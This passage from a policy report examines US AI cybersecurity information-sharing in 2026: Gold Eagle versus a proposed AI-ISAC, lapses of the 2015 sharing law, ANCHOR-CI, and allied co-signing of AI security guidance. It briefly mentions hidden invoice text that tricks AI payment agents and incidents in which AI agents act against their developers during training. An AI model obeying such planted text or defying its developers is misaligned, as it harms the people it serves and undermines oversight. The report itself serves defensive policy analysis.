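Some experts also question whether the Treasury should run it. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which helps explain the choice. But Moussouris pointed out that researchers and software makers have decades of trust in the CERT Coordination Center and working relationships with CISA, and the Treasury has neither. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, which makes security tools for AI-written code, would rather restore CISA's staff and partnerships than build a new system. He also thinks the private sector is handling the problem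 well. Akrites, from the Linux Foundation, and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, do related work alongside Athena.

### Is Gold Eagle a replacement?

No official appears to have called Gold Eagle a replacement for the AI-ISAC. CISA said Gold Eagle was meant to supplement existing private and community efforts, and the White House did not connect the two projects. They are easy to confuse, though. CyberScoop described Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse for "AI cyber threat information", which could also describe an ISAC.

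| | Gold Eagle | AI-ISAC, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Flaws in any software, especially those found with AI | Threats to AI systems and from attackers who use AI |
| Example | A bug in an open-source program that hospitals use | An invoice with hidden text that tricks payment agents |
| Main recipients | Software makers, then agencies and operators | Infrastructure companies, AI developers and government |
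| Intended result | A patch | A warning, with traces to look for and advice |
| Lead | Treasury, with CISA and the Defense Department | DHS, with the Commerce Department's AI center and the National Cyber Director's office |
| Basis | Executive Order 14409 | AI Action Plan recommendation |
| Status in December 2026 | Launched in July; no published results | No public sign of a launch |

Some cases belong to both. A bug in the software that runs a language model is an ordinary flaw, which Gold Eagle could handle, and also a threat to an AI system. But Gold Eagle would be little help to the bank whose payment agent was tricked. There may be no faulty code to patch, and Wiley tells its clients to report active incidents through existing channels instead.

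Gold Eagle could still displace the AI-ISAC in practice. It has an executive order behind it and draws on many of the same officials, AI companies and infrastructure operators. Its launch may have made the AI-ISAC look less urgent, even though most of the AI-ISAC's work remains undone. Existing ISACs and industry's own projects do some of that work, so it seems so far to be moving to other organizations rather than to the working AI-ISAC the administration planned.

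### The 2015 information-sharing law

Gold Eagle, the existing ISACs and any future AI-ISAC all benefit from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law lets companies share signs of an attack, and ways to defend against it, with each other and with the government. It limits their liability, gives them antitrust protection and exempts what they share from public records requests. Its original authorization ran out on September 30, 2025, and Congress has extended it three times, for no more than about eight months at a time.

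| Period | Status of the protections |
|---|---|
| Until September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force, first extension |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force, second extension |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force, third extension |

The dates of the lapses come from Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which cites the agency CISA. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), where "CISA" means the law, Congress made the second extension retroactive to the original expiration. That helps companies that shared information during the first lapse, but not the victims of attacks that other companies kept quiet about because their lawyers couldn't know in October what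 Congress would do in February.

The law currently expires on December 11, 2026. On December 8, House leaders introduced a stopgap bill that would fund the government through March 19 and extend the law again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). If Congress does not act, the law's protections will lapse for a third time.

The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, who wants any long renewal to bar officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, wants a ten-year extension without that condition. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Peters has accused Paul of confusing the law with CISA, the agency that shares its initials. Republicans' complaints about the agency's work on social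 media posts therefore still affect how companies share information about threats, including those involving AI.

A long renewal otherwise has wide support. The administration wants ten years, and 35 industry groups asked Congress in November to use the annual defense bill to extend the law through 2035. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that banks and utilities were among them. A long renewal may become more likely in January, when Democrats take over the Senate. Maggie Hassan, who is likely to lead the committee, co-sponsored Peters' original bill.

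The short extensions seem to have done limited damage so far. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more. An AI-ISAC would depend on those organizations. A senior official said at Gold Eagle's launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal.

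Even a long renewal of the law might not be enough for AI, because Congress wrote it before generative AI existed. In a report released on November 20, GAO relayed experts' concerns that uncertainty about liability was a major reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools, Bureaucracy Times reported. Daniel thinks the law's definitions could already cover much of what AI requires, but he would add terms for newer problems such as distillation attacks. He suggested extending the current law for a few years to give Congress time to update it.

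Mandatory reports could eventually fill part of the gap. A 2022 law requires infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but the requirement doesn't take effect until CISA issues the final rule. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline, and the White House has been reviewing the rule since October 1, 2026.

### CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI

The 2015 law works best for sharing specific pieces of information, such as a malicious file. Companies also need to discuss broader problems with officials, such as what they would do if a widely used AI model failed. From 2006 they could do that under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which exempted their meetings from rules requiring public access.

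Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, ended CIPAC in March 2025. CISA hoped to have a replacement within the next quarter, according to Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025), and a regular call between sectors continued. The replacement took about sixteen months. Meanwhile, the oil and gas industry stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until DHS restored legal protections. This is clearer evidence of lost information sharing than any yet linked to the lapses in the 2015 law.

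DHS announced the new framework, ANCHOR-CI, on July 1, 2026. It has regional and cross-sector councils as well as the older single-sector kind. Andersen had complained that CIPAC had no explicit focus on cybersecurity and made it hard to form groups on narrower subjects, so the new structure could suit AI well. CISA could use it to bring AI developers and infrastructure companies together without waiting for the AI-ISAC, though such a group would hold meetings rather than issue daily warnings.

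ANCHOR-CI also gives CISA's director the final say over who takes part, whereas industries chose their own representatives under CIPAC. *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute, suggests that this could help CISA assemble people faster in an emergency. It also urges CISA to publish its selection criteria, because companies are more likely to speak openly if they trust how the agency chose the other participants.

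Sources disagree about whether ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections. FDD writes that it does, but the DHS filing omits CIPAC's liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. They may mean different protections, since FDD describes CIPAC's exemption from open-meeting rules, while Health-ISAC is concerned about antitrust and regulatory trouble. If both are right, companies can meet officials in private again but are less sure that what they reveal won't be used against them.

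That would be a serious gap for AI incidents. A hospital might be willing to describe a break-in through a known software flaw, since many others have had the same problem, but it could be much more nervous about admitting that its AI system gave patients bad advice after someone tampered with it. CyberScoop reported that Adrienne Lotto of the American Public Power Association told Congress before the launch that CIPAC's liability protections had been critical to open discussion.

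### The end of federal funding for MS-ISAC

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments. CISA's funding agreement with the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs it, ended on September 30, 2025. CISA said this was planned and part of a move to support those governments more directly, with grants, free tools and its own expertise.

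The plan is coherent, but it depends on CISA having the staff to carry it out, and the agency has lost many of its field advisers and ended some of its free services. Many local governments have fewer than five full-time security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), so they can't easily replace lost outside help.

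The MS-ISAC has kept operating. In September 2026, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a trial with OpenAI to test whether AI can help state and local governments find weaknesses and decide which to fix first. If the trial succeeds, AI could give small towns some of the analysis they can't afford to hire people for, though they would still need someone to install the fixes.

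## Coordination with allied agencies

Allied cyber agencies still write and sign AI security guidance with the US. Australia, New Zealand and the UK have signed every main joint guide since November 2023, and Canada has missed only one. The large coalition behind the first guide had shrunk before Trump took office. Three US documents from autumn 2026 may mark a change because no ally co-signed them, although Canada contributed to one. The US has pulled back further in diplomacy, which mostly involves different people.

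### The promise in the roadmap

In Objective 4.5 of the roadmap, CISA promised to "co-develop and co-seal guidance for AI security" with other federal agencies and foreign partners, and to encourage the adoption of international best practices. Helping to develop a guide takes far more work than adding a seal to someone else's, because it requires people who can draft text and debate it with their counterparts abroad.

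Under a separate objective, CISA said it would work with foreign partners to understand new AI-driven threats and share what it learned with the wider community. Agencies can do much of that without publishing anything, so outsiders see little of it.

The first joint guide, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, came out within two weeks of the roadmap. CISA (2023) called it a "landmark collaboration" with the UK and said 23 American and foreign organizations had endorsed it.

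### Who signed what

The table counts countries, not agencies, because some countries signed through more than one agency. It leaves out the two DHS documents from 2024, which had no foreign signers.

| Date | Document | Leading country | Foreign signers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | UK and US | Australia, Canada, Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, UK | 17 |
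| Jan. 2024 | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | Australia | Australia, Canada, Germany, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, UK | 10 |
| Apr. 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | US | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK | 4 |
| **Jan. 20, 2025** | **Change of administration** | | | |
| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | US | Australia, New Zealand, UK | 3 |
| Dec. 2025 | Principles for AI in operational technology | US and Australia | Australia, Canada, Germany, Netherlands, New Zealand, UK | 6 |
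| May 2026 | *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Australia | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK | 4 |
| June 2026 | Five Eyes statement on AI-driven threats | Joint | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK | 4 |
| Sept. 2026 | Warning about Chinese copying of US models | US | None | 0 |
| Oct. 2026 | Guidance for frontier AI developers | US | None | 0 |
| Nov. 2026 | Alert on attackers' use of AI agents | US | None, but Canada contributed | 0 |

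The table also omits CISA's January 2025 playbook because its foreign partners had a looser role. CISA credited "federal, international, and private-sector partners" with helping develop it.

The number of foreign signers fell from 17 on the first guide, in November 2023, to 4 in April 2024, before the change of administration. The same four countries signed the guide on AI agents in May 2026.

The first guide probably attracted so many countries because it came out less than a month after the UK hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, when many governments wanted to join a shared effort. Its broad principles probably also helped, since they are easier for eighteen governments to approve than detailed advice on configuring a server.

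Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Italy, Nigeria, Poland and South Korea signed that first guide but none of the later ones. Israel, Japan, Norway and Singapore signed the first two, and Sweden signed only the second. All of these countries had stopped signing before January 2025. Since then, Germany has returned to sign the December 2025 principles, and the Netherlands has signed for the first time. Those principles address equipment such as pumps and generators, on which both countries have plenty of expertise, so the subject may have influenced their decisions to sign more than relations with Washington did.

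Canada was absent from the May 2025 guide but signed the next two guides and the June 2026 statement. Its absence is the easiest to attribute to politics, since in May 2025 Trump was threatening Canada with tariffs and talking about making it the 51st state. If politics was the reason, the effect didn't last. The reason could also have been administrative, such as a missed deadline for comments.

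The division of labor hasn't changed much either. The US led or co-led two of the three guides before the change of administration and two of the three after it. Australia led the other guide in each period.

CISA's role varied between guides. It shared the lead on the December 2025 principles. On the agentic AI guide, NSA listed CISA among the "other agencies co-sealing" the document, alongside agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. That would fulfill CISA's promise to "co-develop and co-seal" only in part, unless CISA also helped develop the guide.

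### Why the Five Eyes core held

The UK, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber centers are all part of their countries' signals intelligence agencies, the NSA's counterparts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), for example, is part of GCHQ. The partnership between these agencies grew out of cooperation in the Second World War and doesn't depend on CISA.

CISA is a civilian agency, while its four partners sit inside intelligence services. If CISA became too weak to be useful, the partners could work with the NSA instead, and the joint guides would look much the same from outside. People who think the work has moved elsewhere would expect this shift, but there is little sign of it so far. CISA co-led a guide at the end of 2025, and Canada contributed to a CISA alert in November 2026.

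Countries outside the Five Eyes, such as Estonia and Chile, have more to lose because they lack the members' long history with the NSA. A civilian agency is a more natural partner for a government that wants advice on protecting its power grid without involving intelligence agencies.

### American documents without allies

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), published in October 2026, lists no allies as authors. It credits three US bodies: the Commerce Department's AI center, the NSA's security center and CISA. NSA's announcement (2026) again used the word "joins", this time about working with the other US agencies.

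Allies had good reasons to want a part in the guidance, which covers incidents in which AI agents act against their developers' wishes during training or testing. Google DeepMind, one of the main developers, is headquartered in London, and the UK's own AI testing center has a much larger budget than the American one.

Several factors could plausibly explain their absence. The guidance came out in mid-October, less than three weeks after Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI", so an ally that co-signed it would have had to endorse a term its own government doesn't use. The guidance also relies on American standards and refers to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework throughout. One of its ten practices is to notify the government about serious incidents, and each country would want its own procedure and contact point for that.

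The September warning came out three weeks before Trump's order, so the new vocabulary can't explain it. But the warning was about Chinese companies copying American models, so it was mainly an American concern.

Both DHS documents from 2024 were also US-only, and they were written for the owners of US infrastructure. The October guidance is different because CISA and the NSA had usually included allies in their joint advice on securing AI. One such guide is not enough to establish a new policy, but the evidence for one will be much stronger if the next two or three guides on building or running AI also lack allied signers. Agencies could test whether vocabulary explains the lack of allied signers by offering allies a version that uses "AI".

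### Allied guidance without the US

Allied agencies have also published on their own. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) covered AI agents and the speed of cyberattacks in late October, five weeks before CISA's alert on the same subject. Canada's advice on ransomware and social engineering also covers AI-driven attacks. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published around December 1, said that progress in frontier models had changed "the risk calculus" for all organizations.

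Allies also issued AI security guidance without the United States before 2025, so these documents are not a sign that they have stopped wanting to work with Washington. The NCSC published principles for securing machine learning in 2022, more than a year before the first joint guide. France's cyber agency issued its own recommendations on generative AI in April 2024, the same month the NSA released its guide to deploying AI. France and Germany wrote a joint paper on AI coding assistants that October.

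The Franco-German paper is the most important here because it shows that allies were also working together on AI security without the US while Biden was president. A national agency must consider its own laws, reporting lines and companies. A Canadian manufacturer, for example, needs to know whom to call in Ottawa, and a Five Eyes document could include that only by listing contacts for every member country.

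A better sign of separation would be a series of guides that several of the old partners signed without the US, on subjects they used to cover with it. The other Five Eyes countries, at least, have kept including the US in their main joint guides on AI.

### The November 2026 warnings

In November 2026, Canada, the UK and the US each warned about toolkits that use AI agents to break into networks. Canada published its advisory on November 21, the UK followed on November 24 and CISA on November 30. Because the warnings covered the same kind of attack within ten days, they are a useful test of how closely the agencies work together.

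| | Canada | UK | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the toolkits | AI-enabled offensive security tools | Agentic offensive frameworks | Agentic offensive frameworks |
| Toolkits named | ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI | ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix, Darkmoon | ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike, Cyber Strike AI |
| Attacks described | Months of activity against Canadian organizations from servers running ARTEX | Incidents in several sectors since September | "Numerous incidents" in government and critical infrastructure |
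| Most distinctive information | How common each toolkit is | How easy the toolkits are to detect | A list of defensive steps |

CISA and the NCSC agreed on the main point. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC stressed "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". CISA likewise said the toolkits had not changed attackers' techniques. Agreement alone doesn't prove coordination, since competent agencies looking at the same attacks should reach similar conclusions. The shared phrase "agentic offensive frameworks" doesn't prove it either, because Google had used it in the title of a blog post that CISA linked to.

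The direct evidence of coordination with Canada is CISA's acknowledgement that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had "contributed to this Alert". CISA didn't describe the contribution, which could have been anything from a quick review of the draft to a detailed briefing on the toolkits. All three toolkits that Canada had named also appear in CISA's alert.

The evidence of coordination with the UK is weaker. CISA linked to the British warning but did not credit the NCSC with any contribution. The British post had three authors, all from the NCSC. CISA knew about the post by November 30, but could have found it after it was published. The two agencies may well have talked beforehand, since they had signed a joint statement on AI threats in June, but neither warning shows that they did.

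CISA coordinated its alert with one ally to some extent, but nobody issued a joint warning. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) reports that the developer of ARTEX stopped publishing its code on October 8, by which time people had copied it more than 12,000 times. Attackers who had a copy could keep using it. With incidents under way, each agency had a reason to publish as soon as its own text was ready instead of waiting for five governments to approve one, which may explain the lack of a joint warning.

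Readers of CISA's alert missed useful information from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The Centre had measured the servers behind these toolkits worldwide and linked about 46 percent to ARTEX, 28 percent to CyberStrikeAI and 14 percent to PentAGI. A security team could use those figures to decide which toolkit to look for first. The Centre also made clear that people still choose the targets and oversee the attacks, which CISA's alert didn't state explicitly.

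Martin reported that the NCSC also called the toolkits noisy, so they are easy to detect for now, though future ones might be stealthier. Their current noisiness is encouraging for a small company with basic monitoring. CISA had the most practical list of defenses and had responded to incidents itself. A joint alert could have combined all of this in a few pages. Instead, an American reader of CISA's version had to follow two links to get the rest.

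CISA published last of the three, although the FBI had already issued its own warning about ARTEX. Under the roadmap, CISA was supposed to learn about emerging threats from foreign partners and pass the information on. It did that in November, nine days after Canada had told the public.

### Cuts to international staff

The people who manage relations with foreign agencies are often separate from those who write technical guidance. At CISA, many of these international staff worked in the Stakeholder Engagement Division, which the administration has cut and wants to close almost entirely. Any remaining international work would then have to move elsewhere in the agency.

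Closing an international office could do more harm than the list of signers suggests. Analysts who already know each other can keep exchanging drafts, but somebody has to introduce new ones, negotiate the agreements that let agencies share sensitive material, and find out why a country such as Japan has stopped signing. The effects would probably take a few years to appear, and would show up first among countries that work with CISA only occasionally.

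The State Department lost staff too when it laid off more than 1,300 employees in July 2025. The layoffs affected its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which was set up in 2022 to lead US cyber diplomacy. The department moved part of the work on cyber threats to a new bureau for emerging threats. The diplomats negotiated with other governments about rules for cyberspace and organized help for countries under attack. They didn't write the guides on AI data or AI agents, which is one reason work on those guides could continue without them.

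### Withdrawals and the Paris Call

On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the US to withdraw from 66 international organizations. At least three deal with cybersecurity or related subjects:

- The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise helps governments coordinate training and other assistance for countries with weaker cyber defenses.
- The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, in Helsinki, studies campaigns that combine methods such as cyberattacks, sabotage and disinformation.
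- The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet.

None of the three produced the joint AI guides, and the US signed two more guides or statements with its Five Eyes partners within six months of the order. The withdrawal from the Global Forum could still affect AI security indirectly, because the forum was one place where the US could have arranged help for countries that lack people to secure ordinary servers. Those countries will struggle to follow advice on AI agents.

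The US also stayed out of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed. They promised to allow outside testing of AI "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines.

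The US absence from the Paris Call is weak evidence of American isolation, because only six countries signed and at least twelve of the eighteen countries behind the November 2023 guidelines did not. Canada signed on November 9 and was credited in CISA's alert three weeks later, which shows how little the two kinds of cooperation depend on each other.

The promise to share alerts could eventually overlap with the agencies' work. If the signers built a working channel for AI incidents, US agencies might learn about some incidents later than France would, unless Canada or one of the companies told them.

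### Trust and intelligence sharing

Nothing in the joint guides or the November warnings supports the claim that allies now trust US agencies less, or the claim that they send them less intelligence, after the layoffs and withdrawals. Neither follows from the cuts themselves. The same documents can't show that trust is intact, because an ally might sign a public guide while holding back a secret report.

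British officials' public comments that month don't settle the question. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quoted the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, on old vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit at scale. Horne was discussing the threat to Britain, not the condition of CISA. Serving officials also have good reason to be polite about an ally whose intelligence they need, so neither praise nor silence from them would prove much about CISA's condition.

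Records of day-to-day cooperation would be more informative. CISA could publish how many warnings it received from foreign agencies each year, how quickly it passed them to American companies, and how many foreign requests for help it answered. These totals wouldn't reveal secrets, and they would show any decline in cooperation with partners outside the Five Eyes, most of which have signed none of the main joint AI guides published after January 2024.
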